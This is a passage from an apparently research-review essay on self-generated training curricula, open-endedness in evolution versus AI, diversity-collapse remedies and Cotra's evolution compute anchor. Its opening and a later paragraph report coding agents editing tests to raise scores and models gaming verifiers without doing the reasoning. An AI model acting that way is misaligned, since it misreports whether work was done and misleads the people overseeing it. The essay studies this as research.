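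An agent that edits the tests can raise its score while the software remains broken. Other agents game the scoring less openly. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) finds that models can satisfy a verifier by exploiting its assumptions about what counts as correct, without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require.

### Training with and without a validity check

A generator that writes its own tasks can also damage the test by writing tasks that have no definite answer. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied this with a four-billion-parameter language model that, as in Absolute Zero, writes short Python programs as proposer and predicts their output as solver. Pu and colleagues varied three things:

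- **The gate.** With the gate on, a puzzle enters the training pool only if its program runs and prints the same thing twice. With the gate off, any readable puzzle enters.
- **The solver's reward.** This either checks each answer against the program's true output or measures agreement. Under the agreement reward, the solver answers 16 times, and an answer that appears k times earns k/16, whether or not it is correct.
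- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solver's success rate, which the system works out using either the true output or the output that the proposer itself claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations on whole numbers. Any expression that its interpreter accepts has exactly one answer, a whole number, whereas a Python program may print something different each time it runs. The table gives final accuracy on test puzzles for seven of the eight combinations.

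| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
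| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the gate improved greatly, while every run without it lost almost all of the model's initial ability. Even rewarding the solver for true outputs didn't help. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on accidents, such as the order in which Python listed the members of a set. The recorded answer to such a puzzle is only one of several possible outputs, so understanding the program correctly doesn't reliably earn reward.

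Solvers rewarded when their answers agreed failed in another way. The easiest way to agree is to settle on one answer, right or wrong. Within about 200 training steps, their agreement reward was close to its maximum and their true accuracy was close to zero. Pu and colleagues call it a paradox that the collapse came faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner puzzles, on which the solver's answers agree more easily.

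In the tiny language, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting level without the gate. Pu and colleagues say the language's interpreter acts as an implicit gate, since it can't produce ambiguous answers. Solvers rewarded for agreement still collapsed. Ambiguous output can't have caused that collapse, so it is less clear how the gate protects solvers. The improvements with the gate were small. Each score comes from 150 puzzles, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points, so a rise from 0.53 to 0.61 could be partly luck, though the fall to 0.18 is too large to be luck.

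Pu and colleagues also tried letting through a fraction of the invalid Python programs, with the solver's reward based on agreement and the proposer's on claimed outputs. Test accuracy was 0.674 when no invalid programs got through, 0.668 when 5% did, 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%. In the training data, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 at 5%. On a broader set of test questions, accuracy at 40% was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average could have missed the failure.

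Letting invalid programs through later in training also reduced accuracy. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of invalid programs through. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a run that kept the gate strict.

The strict gate didn't produce endless improvement either. Learning was fast for about 160 steps, slower until about step 440, and then stopped. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's puzzles were entering the pool. A valid test can keep a self-generated curriculum from collapsing, but it doesn't supply new ideas. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

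These results come from one small model, and Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the exact leak rate at which training fails may not carry over to other systems. They also don't compare their gate with anything in nature. But their results suggest a reason for caution about the comparison with evolution. For living things, physics acts as the gate and also supplies the true outputs. Every challenge an organism faces has an actual outcome, and whether a population survives a drought depends on the actual rainfall, not on what its members agree is true. Because life has never had to evolve without this gate, its long history without a collapse of this kind tells us little about whether a closed training loop will stay stable.

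Sexual selection comes closest to an exception. A peacock's tail helps him mate because peahens prefer it, and the preference can spread with the tail because the offspring of choosy females tend to inherit both. The tail therefore succeeds partly because females agree in preferring it. But the physical world still limits the tail, since a male whose tail was too heavy would be caught by a predator before he could mate. There is no such limit on a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself.

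### Organisms that remake their surroundings

Organisms change the conditions they live in, so the contrast between a designer's fixed world and the natural world may seem too sharp. Beavers dam streams and then live in the ponds. Earthworms alter the soil that later earthworms burrow in. Biologists call this niche construction when the changes affect how natural selection acts on the organisms themselves or on others. The largest case may be the oxygen that early photosynthesisers released.

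Living things have helped to create the challenges they face. This suggests that a training world will be more like nature if learners can alter it in lasting ways that matter to other learners. The hiders' shelters are a modest example, since they forced the seekers to learn about ramps. But the arena was new for each game, so no agent inherited a shelter from an earlier game.

Niche construction alone doesn't remove the ceiling on novelty. The hide-and-seek agents could rearrange their world, but they still had only six stages of strategy. They could move a box or lock it, but they couldn't cut it up, burn it or make it into something else. Fixed laws can't be what ends novelty, because nature's laws haven't changed in four billion years and evolution still produces new things. Those laws allow matter to combine into an enormous variety of forms, such as wood, shells and nervous systems,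 each of which can become part of another organism's problem. A designer would need laws with similar scope, which may take a lot of computation to simulate.

Organisms can change their environment, but they can't change what counts as evolutionary success. A beaver can make swimming well more important in its valley, but it can't make a leaking dam hold water without repairing it, or gain descendants by altering a record of how many it has. Human medicine has changed which inherited conditions are fatal, but people who die in childhood still leave no children. By contrast, a coding agent that can edit its own test files can change what counts as success without fixing the software.

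## Two roles in a loop and many lineages in an ecosystem

A beaver's dam gives frogs a pond to breed in. Herons come to eat the frogs, parasitic worms infect them, and tadpoles of several species compete for the same algae. These pressures act at the same time, and a response that helps with one can make another worse. A tadpole that keeps still is harder for a predator to notice, but it eats less than more active tadpoles.

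In many co-evolving curricula, all the pressure on the learner comes from a single task generator. Sometimes the same language model writes the tasks and solves them, as in Absolute Zero.

A loop with a proposer and a solver keeps the same two roles throughout, whereas an ecosystem can gain new ways for organisms to live. Once there are frogs, a worm can live inside them, and something smaller can live inside the worm. Lineages can also combine. Mitochondria, which supply energy in the cells of animals and plants, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Leibo and colleagues count the emergence of cells with mitochondria among the innovations that most influenced later life.

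No species in the pond is rewarded for giving another species useful practice, whereas a proposer's reward depends on the solver's results. While this works, the proposer is a better source of practice than a frog. But the solver has no other source of new problems if its proposer keeps generating the same one, whereas the frogs still face worms and rivals if herons disappear from the valley.

Starting with many lineages doesn't guarantee that they will last. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) reviews why simulated evolution tends to lose its variety. One cause is competitive exclusion, which occurs when several lineages live in the same way and the one that multiplies fastest eventually crowds out the others. A system left with one dominant behaviour then retains no record of the alternatives it discovered earlier.

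### Going round in circles

Two adapting sides can keep changing without getting better. Suppose A and B play rock-paper-scissors and take turns learning. A starts with rock, and in each round one of them trains until it has the best response to the other's current move.

| Round | Who learns | A plays | B plays | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | rock | paper | B |
| 2 | A | scissors | paper | A |
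| 3 | B | scissors | rock | B |
| 4 | A | paper | rock | A |
| 5 | B | paper | scissors | B |
| 6 | A | rock | scissors | A |
| 7 | B | rock | paper | B |

Round 7 is the same as round 1. After round 6, A is playing rock again, and it would lose to the paper that B played in round 1. A chart of either learner's score would still show repeated success, because from round 2 on, each learner goes from losing every game to winning every game.

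Most games also involve skill, which can accumulate. But a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so learning to beat a new opponent can overwrite what it learned about earlier ones. Leibo and colleagues warn that a new version may then lose to an old one, and tactics that had died out can return. Even strong Go programs can't be ranked in a simple order. They cite an analysis that found rock-paper-scissors relationships among versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen.

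Cycles can be hard to detect from a system's outputs. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Training should end when the fakes, as a group, match the real images. Guttenberg and colleagues cite a study of several versions of this method in which the images appeared to have settled, though the networks' parameters might still have been cycling.

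Natural populations cycle too. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, have three mating strategies, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third, and the most common one changes every few years. Such a cycle may preserve all three strategies, but it doesn't lead to a fourth.

### Archives, populations and crowding

The simplest remedy is to save past opponents and keep training against them. Leibo and colleagues say that successful self-play programs generally use as large and varied a set of old opponents as they can. They also describe a more systematic method, Policy Space Response Oracles. It keeps a pool of strategies, calculates the mixture of them that is hardest to exploit, trains a best answer to that mixture and adds the answer to the pool. In rock-paper-scissors it would go as follows:

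1. The pool contains only rock. The best answer is paper, which joins the pool.
2. With rock and paper available, the hardest mixture to exploit is paper every time. The best answer is scissors, which joins the pool.
3. With all three available, the hardest mixture to exploit plays each a third of the time. No answer does better than break even, so the search ends.

The pool reaches a way of playing that nobody can exploit, which A and B would never do by taking turns. It preserves old discoveries, which stops the players from repeating them as if they were new, but it can't add a fourth move. A larger game has more to discover and also requires more computation, since comparing every pair in a pool of 100 strategies takes 4,950 match-ups.

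Another remedy is to train a population, so that each learner meets a range of current opponents. AlphaStar did this with its exploiters. A population can still lose its variety by chance. If all the rock players in a small population happen to die out, the scissors players beat the paper players and soon only scissors players remain. Guttenberg and colleagues note that a limited population size can reduce variety even when the stable outcome would be a mixture of types.

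Malthusian reinforcement learning lets the population size change. Suppose two agents live on an island with a rich patch of food nearby and a poorer one further away. Both learn to feed at the nearby patch. Because they do well, the next episodes contain four agents of their kind, and then eight. This growth crowds the nearby patch and leaves less food for each agent, so some now do better by learning the route to the distant one.

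Leibo and colleagues say that this pressure from crowding gets learners out of poor solutions where the best single-agent methods of the time stayed stuck. Their method is closer to an ecosystem than a proposer and solver are, because no group is rewarded for giving another group useful practice. But crowding can drive agents only towards opportunities that the world already contains. Once agents occupy every patch, a larger population makes food scarcer but doesn't necessarily give them anything new to learn.

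### Proposers that repeat themselves

Language models have a related problem. A proposer can find one kind of question that earns a good reward and keep generating it, rather than cycling through old ideas.

Two studies from 2026 examined this in R-Zero, which makes its proposer and solver from copies of the same model. The solver answers each mathematics question several times, and the proposer gets the highest reward when about half the answers agree with the most common one. R-Zero treats this answer as correct, since no outside program checks it. It also penalises questions that share too much wording with others in the same batch.

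In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) sorted generated questions by meaning into 128 clusters built from about 12,500 existing competition problems. The model's questions covered 89 clusters before R-Zero training and 65 after. One cluster then held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them asked for the smallest number that makes one polynomial divisible by another. The wording penalty didn't prevent this repetition.

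*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the narrowing happened between the first and second of five iterations, while measures of repeated wording barely changed. The paper's explanation is that a game's rules force an opponent to improve to remain challenging, whereas a proposer that writes tasks in ordinary language can keep its reward by reusing any template that makes the solver's answers disagree, including one that is merely confusing.

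A reliable checker doesn't prevent this. Bailey and colleagues saw their proposer drift towards theorems full of "or" even though Lean checked every proof. They found that collapse can also begin with the solver. With one common training method, the solver started giving almost the same answer at every attempt, so it solved each problem either every time or never, and the proposer got no reward for either kind of problem.

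The three teams tried different remedies. Mishra's program, Prism, counts how often the proposer has recently used each cluster and carries the counts over between iterations. If n is a cluster's count and n̄ is the average over all clusters, the reward is:

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄))

A question in an unused cluster gets a reward of six times its difficulty score. One in an average cluster gets 2.8 times its score, and one in a cluster with 50 times the average number of questions gets almost no bonus. The difficulty score is zero unless between 50% and 90% of the solver's answers agree, so a rare question that is far too hard for the solver gets no reward.

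Dineen and colleagues' remedy is vocabulary dropout, which stops the proposer from using a random 15% or 25% of its tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text. The program picks a new random set for each batch so that the proposer can't settle on fixed substitutes. Besides using their language-model judge, Bailey and colleagues show the proposer an unsolved theorem and prompt it to write a simpler, related one.

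| Study | Measure of variety | Without the remedy | With the remedy | Solver's result without → with | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | Clusters in use, of 128 | 65 | 107 | 79.6% → 81.0% on one test | 4 iterations |
| Dineen and colleagues, larger model | Different tokens used | 1,881 | 2,868 | 39.4% → 43.8%, average of six tests | 5 iterations |
| Bailey and colleagues, with and without the judge | Theorems whose conclusions use "or" | Over 80% | Close to the target theorems' rate, under 10% | 65.5% → 67.1% of targets, long-run projection | About 200 rounds |

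All three remedies increased variety while the tests lasted, but the solvers' gains are less certain. Prism's gains came from a single 4-billion-parameter model and depended on the size of the bonus. When Mishra replaced the 5 in the formula with 1 or 8, the solver did worse than with R-Zero. He also measured variety with the same clusters that the program rewarded, and he recommends checking the result with other measures.

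With vocabulary dropout, the questions were still changing in the fifth iteration, long after they had levelled off in ordinary training. A 15% mask raised a smaller model's average from 38.3% to 39.3%, but a 25% mask lowered it to 36.5%. With or without the mask, the proposers also got worse at answering their own questions, falling from 56–81% correct in the first iteration to about 32–39% in the last. The extra variety still seemed useful. When Dineen and colleagues trained a fresh model only on vocabulary-dropout questions whose answers another model had confirmed, it averaged 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for one trained on confirmed questions from ordinary R-Zero.

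Bailey and colleagues' run is the best evidence that a remedy can last. The judge's scores stayed high throughout. Without the judge, the proposer started producing many more solvable problems after about 4 million attempts, when the tangled conclusions took over, but the extra problems didn't help the solver prove more of the target theorems. A much shorter experiment might have missed the collapse, which is a reason to be cautious about tests of four or five iterations, even though an iteration and a round are different amounts of training.

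The judge's projected benefit of 1.6 percentage points is small, given that Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Showing the proposer unsolved theorems seems to have mattered more. With neither the theorems nor the judge, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning without a proposer. A fixed proposer helped until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write. The full system proved almost 10% of 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. But Bailey and colleagues expect that for the hardest problems the judge will also have to learn, because the most useful intermediate problems will change as the solver improves.

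Each remedy adds pressure from outside the proposer and solver. Prism uses a map of human-written problems, vocabulary dropout uses random restrictions, and Bailey and colleagues use a list of theorems. In a pond, other species provide this pressure without anyone planning it. The studies suggest that a proposer and solver need outside pressure, but its source may not have to be alive or even adaptive.

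### Worlds without a reward

Some researchers have tried to simulate the ecosystem itself. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes a simulation of thousands of agents in a grid of 200 by 400 cells, which ran for a million steps without a reset. The agents had no reward to maximise. An agent reproduced if it kept its energy above a threshold for long enough, and died if its energy fell too low. Its offspring inherited a slightly altered copy of its neural network. Food grew fastest near other food, so agents that ate everything in one place destroyed their own supply.

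At first food was plentiful, and most agents moved constantly. When it became scarce, after about 200,000 steps, a second strategy spread, in which agents stayed beside a patch of food and ate sparingly while it regrew. From then on, these foragers coexisted with travellers that crossed the grid and ate whatever they found. One strategy had taken over in an earlier simulation of a similar world, where the agents with the best scores reproduced. This suggests that a minimum standard for reproduction may preserve more variety than selecting the highest scorers, although the earlier agents were also simpler.

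Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 of the evolved agents alone in small worlds. Nine ate more cautiously where food was abundant than where it was scarce. When the researchers allowed agents to reproduce during a test, average consumption rose, apparently because the new agents added competition. These behaviours are fairly subtle for agents that evolved without any rewards. But three of the five original runs collapsed, and most of the findings come from one of the other two.

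*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger worlds, the largest with more than a million cells and over 60,000 agents. The agents need water, energy and biomass, the material from which they make offspring. The total biomass never changes. When an agent dies, whatever it was carrying stays in its cell for others to eat.

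In one world with a beach beside the sea, agents kept wandering inland and dying. Their bodies carried biomass out of the water, so the population at sea shrank. But any agent that could walk inland, eat and find its way back would have a rich supply of food to itself. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining. They ran the beach world at five sizes, with and without a compass sense that let agents detect which way they were facing. Each row below covers four runs with a compass and four without.

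| Width and height in cells | Compass: mining | Compass: extinct | No compass: mining | No compass: extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A further 192 runs compared the 128-cell and 512-cell worlds. At any given time, populations in the larger worlds were about six times as likely to start mining, and their extinction rate was 4% as high. Bejjani and colleagues attribute this to the larger populations, which are less likely to fall to zero and produce more mutations, so they try out more kinds of behaviour.

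Size clearly made mining more reliable, but the table doesn't show that it was necessary. Agents with a compass learned to mine even in some of the smallest worlds. A 512-cell world also has the same area as sixteen 128-cell worlds, which is a large advantage in any search that depends on luck. If each small world had only a one-in-ten chance of producing miners, at least one of sixteen would do so 81% of the time. On the beach, mining without a compass is the best candidate for a behaviour that needs a large world, but it appeared in just one of the largest runs. Agents without a compass also mined in three of four 512-cell worlds where the land was an island, so the terrain mattered too.

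Predation appeared at every world size tested. In an all-ocean world, agents that could see their surroundings attacked on at most about 1.5% of steps and killed roughly three agents for every four attacks. In the largest world, blind agents attacked about four times as often but killed only one agent for every four attacks. Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates in other runs, but those rates were unstable, and some of the kills may have come from agents crowding together. Larger worlds mainly made the difference between sighted and blind agents more consistent.

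These simulated ecosystems are far less varied than natural ones. Bejjani and colleagues gave every agent the same type of neural network and the same nine actions, including attacking and reproducing. Evolution shaped when agents used those actions, but it couldn't add a tenth or give an agent a new kind of body. Hamon and colleagues found two main ways of living, whereas biologists have described well over a million species. The reported behaviours include nothing like a parasite living inside a host, or two lineages that can't live without each other.

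Mining is a small example of organisms creating a new way of living for others, since it depended on food that earlier agents had left behind. It didn't lead to a long series of further innovations. In a representative run, agents had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population changed little over the remaining 1.8 million steps. In one of the largest worlds, biomass built up again on parts of the beach, and agents evolved mining a second time.

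### Whether one network can replace an ecosystem

Leibo and colleagues' account of the "problem problem" supports the view that continuing novelty requires the interactions of an ecosystem. Hamon and colleagues add that lasting feedback between a population and its food can't develop if researchers reset the world after every generation. In their study, foragers learned to limit their eating only after earlier generations had eaten too much.

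Guttenberg and colleagues argue that neural networks are not inherently less open-ended than evolving populations. They think networks have a reputation for being so mainly because machine-learning researchers usually train them to get the best score on a fixed task. A single network can produce many different outputs, and in their view those outputs can serve as the population.

Ordinary training tends to destroy this variety. Suppose the right answer to a question is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, and the penalty is the square of the error. A network that must give one answer does best by always outputting 5, which is never right and has a penalty of 25. Guttenberg and colleagues suggest letting the network answer several times and penalising only its best attempt. If it outputs 0 or 10 at random and has eight attempts, it misses the right answer on average once in 256 questions.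 The average penalty falls to about 0.4, so training now favours giving both answers.

They compare this with the minimum standards used in evolutionary programs, since most attempts can be poor as long as one is good enough. They concede that it works badly when the outputs are very complicated, because a random attempt is unlikely to come close. Their more ambitious example is the generative adversarial network. One network finds a way that fakes differ from real images, the other corrects it, and the first looks for another difference. This resembles an arms race, but it ends when the fakes contain no detectable differences, because the real images then provide no further challenge.

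Guttenberg and colleagues also ask whether complexity can keep growing. If the pressure towards more complexity weakens as a system becomes more complex, growth will eventually stop, however strong the pressure was at first. They cite evidence that computing time and training data limit large networks, while the learning method itself shows no sign of saturating. This supports the idea that a network could keep absorbing new things, but it doesn't explain where the new data would come from, which is the problem an ecosystem is supposed to solve.

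The second view has a much better chance now than it had in 2018, because pretrained language models start with an enormous range of human knowledge. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* tests how much of that range they use when asked to invent tasks. It measures variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of clearly different kinds of item in a set. A reference set of 175 example tasks scored 20.0. When models were prompted without examples, 1,000 tasks from DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, 1,000 from GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and two other models scored lower. When the prompt drew on the whole reference set, the generated tasks scored 29.1.

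The models could therefore generate many more kinds of task than they did without help. This test only involved prompting, so it doesn't show what would happen over a long training run. Mishra's results suggest that training may reduce the range of tasks further unless something counteracts it. Guttenberg and colleagues anticipated this need and proposed borrowing evolutionary programs' methods for preserving variety, and Prism does something very similar.

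An archive can therefore keep old solutions and opponents available, as an ecosystem does, and a pretrained model can supply a wide range of problems without any other lineages. There is much less evidence that either can keep creating kinds of problem found in neither the archive nor the training text. Prism, for example, has no cluster for a type of mathematics missing from its original 12,500 problems. The ecological simulations don't show that many lineages can keep creating new kinds of problem either. Their novelty soon slowed, though their worlds allowed too few kinds of action to test many lineages fairly.

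### An experiment that could decide

A fair comparison would use one rich world, in which objects can combine into new objects with new properties. Its laws should be unfamiliar, so that a language model can't simply recall solutions from its training text. Researchers would give the same amount of computation to each of five systems:

- one proposer and one solver
- the same pair with an archive of past tasks and solvers
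- the same pair with an archive and a pretrained model as the proposer
- hundreds of lineages that share the world and compete, cooperate and feed on one another
- the same number of lineages, each alone in its own copy of the world

The fifth system matters because a large ecosystem has both more attempts and more interactions. If isolated lineages discover as much as interacting ones, the extra attempts explain the benefit. Bejjani and colleagues' comparison of world sizes can't fully separate the effects of attempts and interactions.

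The researchers would count problems that no earlier learner in the same system could solve, but a later one did, and that required a skill useful elsewhere. No system should be rewarded for increasing the measure of variety. The runs would have to continue well past the point where simple proposer-solver training levels off, with enough repeats to distinguish a real difference from luck.

If only the interacting lineages kept finding new problems, and more lineages kept them going for longer, that would be strong evidence that ecological richness matters. If the archive or the pretrained proposer did so for as long, a designer could do without the ecosystem, at least in that world. If all five stopped at about the same time, that would suggest that the laws of the world set the limit, and the experimenters would need a richer world to settle the question about lineages.

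## How much computation evolution used

No experiment with simulated lineages could use anything close to the computation that went into the history of life. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of that amount. It forecasts when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning an AI system with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. One of its six methods, the evolution anchor, assumes that training such a system would take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Cotra measures computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

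### The estimate and the gap

Cotra multiplies three rough figures:

- Neurons first appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- About 10²¹ animals with tiny nervous systems were alive at any given time. She bases this on nematodes, a group of small worms.
- Each worm's nervous system performs about 10,000 operations a second. The best-studied nematode has roughly 7,500 connections between its neurons.

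10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second = 10⁴¹ operations

Larger brains add little to the total. If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, all the humans alive today perform about 7 × 10²⁴ a second, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵. Humans also didn't exist for most of the past 600 million years, while Cotra thinks the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same.

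Training Grok 4, xAI's language model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to a September 2025 estimate. That is about as much computation as animal evolution used in 50 seconds. Evolution used about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much in total, which training runs would match in about 20 years if they grew fivefold every year. Newer models may have used more computation than Grok 4, but starting from a run ten times as large would bring that date forward by only about a year and a half.

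The growth rate matters more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold a year, which would lengthen the wait to about 26 years. It also reports that better algorithms triple the usefulness of each operation every year. Counting both would shorten the wait to 14 years, but those algorithms improve the training of current AI models and might do little for a simulation of evolution.

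Growth may also stop long before then. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, Cotra expected the price of computation to stop falling once it had dropped by a factor of a million. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and that entire drop is still to come. After the drop, a run 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large would still cost $2 × 10¹⁶, more than 100 times the world's annual economic output.

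Neither figure in the comparison is precise. AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware and the length of training. For evolution, the number of nematodes alone is uncertain by a factor of 100, and nobody knows how many computer operations are equivalent to a neuron's activity. Cotra's estimate spans about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). She gives only a 10% probability that the evolution anchor is the best guide to how much computation developers will need, and another 10% that they will need even more.

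Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had earlier estimated a much wider range by counting neurons. They assume 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiply by ten to cover other animals. Simulating one neuron takes from about 1 to 10¹⁰ operations a second, depending on the detail. They conclude that a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, or between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. The lower total looks like a mistake, because even one operation per neuron per second gives 3 × 10⁴¹.

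### Reasons the true figure could be higher

Cotra's estimate counts only the computation done by animals' neurons and leaves out the world the animals evolved in. Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that a program can't calculate what a neuron does without also calculating what the animal sees and touches. Even the Go program AlphaGo needed a simulated board. He doesn't know how detailed a world would have to be to produce intelligent life, and considers anything from the video game Minecraft to a planet with a full atmosphere.

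In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the computation needed for Sempere's examples. Running the hardware for Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and running a supercomputer's model of the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹ operations, although a single copy of Minecraft couldn't keep track of 10²¹ worms.

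A better reply is to estimate how much detail a generous amount of computation could simulate. Running the simulated world at 4 × 10²⁴ operations a second would increase Cotra's total by less than half. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10¹² operations a second for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, comparable to a good graphics card. This may be enough if the world needs detail only at the scale of large animals. If every worm needed its own detailed surroundings, each requiring 10¹¹ operations a second, the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ operations.

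Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence would copy nature closely. An abstract world designed to reward reasoning could take far less computation to simulate. In many co-evolving curricula, the computation used by the environment hardly matters, because checking a proof or running a short program takes little computation compared with running a large language model. It matters much more when the environment has to simulate many bodies and terrain.

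One blogger whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss went further and counted every atom in living things and their surroundings, assuming one operation per atom per second. This gives 10⁶⁰ operations, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is still far too few to simulate the molecules. But it is hard to see why intelligence would depend on the position of each atom.

The energy available on Earth also limits how much computation evolution could have used. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and Landauer's principle, a law of physics, gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Ahuja and Schmidt describe how the researcher Ege Erdil combined the two, then lowered the result because real systems are far less efficient and most of the energy never went into evolution. He arrived at 10⁴⁵ operations over a billion years.

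Ahuja and Schmidt's versions assume that all this energy produced computation as efficiently as a human body or brain does, which gives upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations. If these bounds are right, Cotra's estimate is slightly too high. But at the efficiency of a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, a billion years of the Earth's energy would produce about 2 × 10⁴⁷ operations, so the published bounds must depend on much lower inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that converting energy into operations may be fundamentally flawed, partly because simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself.

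| What the estimate counts | Operations | Years of fivefold growth from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 17 to 35 |
| Neurons, plus detailed surroundings for every worm | 10⁴⁸ | 30 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ | 48 |
| The Earth's energy, with Erdil's deductions | 10⁴⁵ | 26 |
| The Earth's energy, at the efficiency of a body or brain | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 19 to 20 |

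The last column is only arithmetic, since growth at that rate would become unaffordable long before most of these dates.

### Reasons a designer could need less

Evolution was not a search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. In a very dangerous place, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same fatal mutations recur. Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search for intelligence would need.

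Shulman and Bostrom say avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and that they can't narrow it down. Starting from Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations, saving five orders of magnitude leaves two billion times the computation used to train Grok 4, and saving ten leaves 20,000 times. Saving 25 leaves 10¹⁶ operations, which a graphics card could perform in about three hours. Nobody has evolved a mind with so little computation, so the largest saving is plausible only if evolution used far more computation than Cotra thinks.

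Natural selection also gets little information from each life. If half of the young in a population survive to breed, whether one of them survives provides one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The animal's genome may contain many new mutations, and its survival doesn't show which of them helped.

Most neural networks learn from gradients instead. A gradient shows how much a small increase in each parameter would improve or worsen the network's score. A training algorithm can calculate it with a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Getting the same information by changing one parameter at a time would take a million trials for a network with a million parameters. The advantage over evolution is smaller than this suggests, because a population tests many mutations at once and sexual reproduction can combine the good ones.

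Gradients help less when a learner has to wait for its results. A model that learns to predict text gets a correction at every word. A model that repairs software may give hundreds of commands before the verifier reports success or failure. If its success rate is p, the average information in that report is:

−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits

A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information on average when the learner's chance of success is 0.5, and about 0.29 bits when it is 0.95. This is another reason for generators to aim at tasks the learner sometimes solves. The gradient update adjusts every parameter based on the result, but the result contains no more information than an animal's survival does.

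Cotra's other estimates suggest how much computation this delay could add. They assume that developers use gradients to train a network that performs about ten times as many operations a second as a human brain. The estimates depend mainly on how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network improved it. If half a minute is enough, her middle estimate is 10³¹ operations, a ten-billionth of what evolution used. If it takes nine hours, she gets 3 × 10³⁴, and if it takes a year, 10³⁸, a thousandth of what evolution used. These figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so they are probably too high now. But they imply that curricula made of long tasks would lose much of the advantage that gradients provide.

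### Starting from human text

Cotra's evolution anchor starts with roughly a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells, so her total leaves out the billions of years in which life developed from chemistry to cells. A curriculum for a language model starts much further along, because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

Human thought took far less computation than the evolution of the brains that produced it. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so all human thinking comes to about 10³⁵ operations, a millionth of Cotra's estimate for evolution. Writing records a small part of the results. A model trained on this writing can learn to prove a theorem or repair a program without repeating the search that produced mathematicians and programmers.

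Nobody can measure how much computation pretraining on human text saves, because text contains people's conclusions but very little of the brain activity that produced them. Pretraining also takes a great deal of computation, since the model has to learn its own way of producing similar text. But the saving is clearly large, because Absolute Zero's model could already write working programs before it set itself any puzzles, whereas POET's walkers started out unable to walk.

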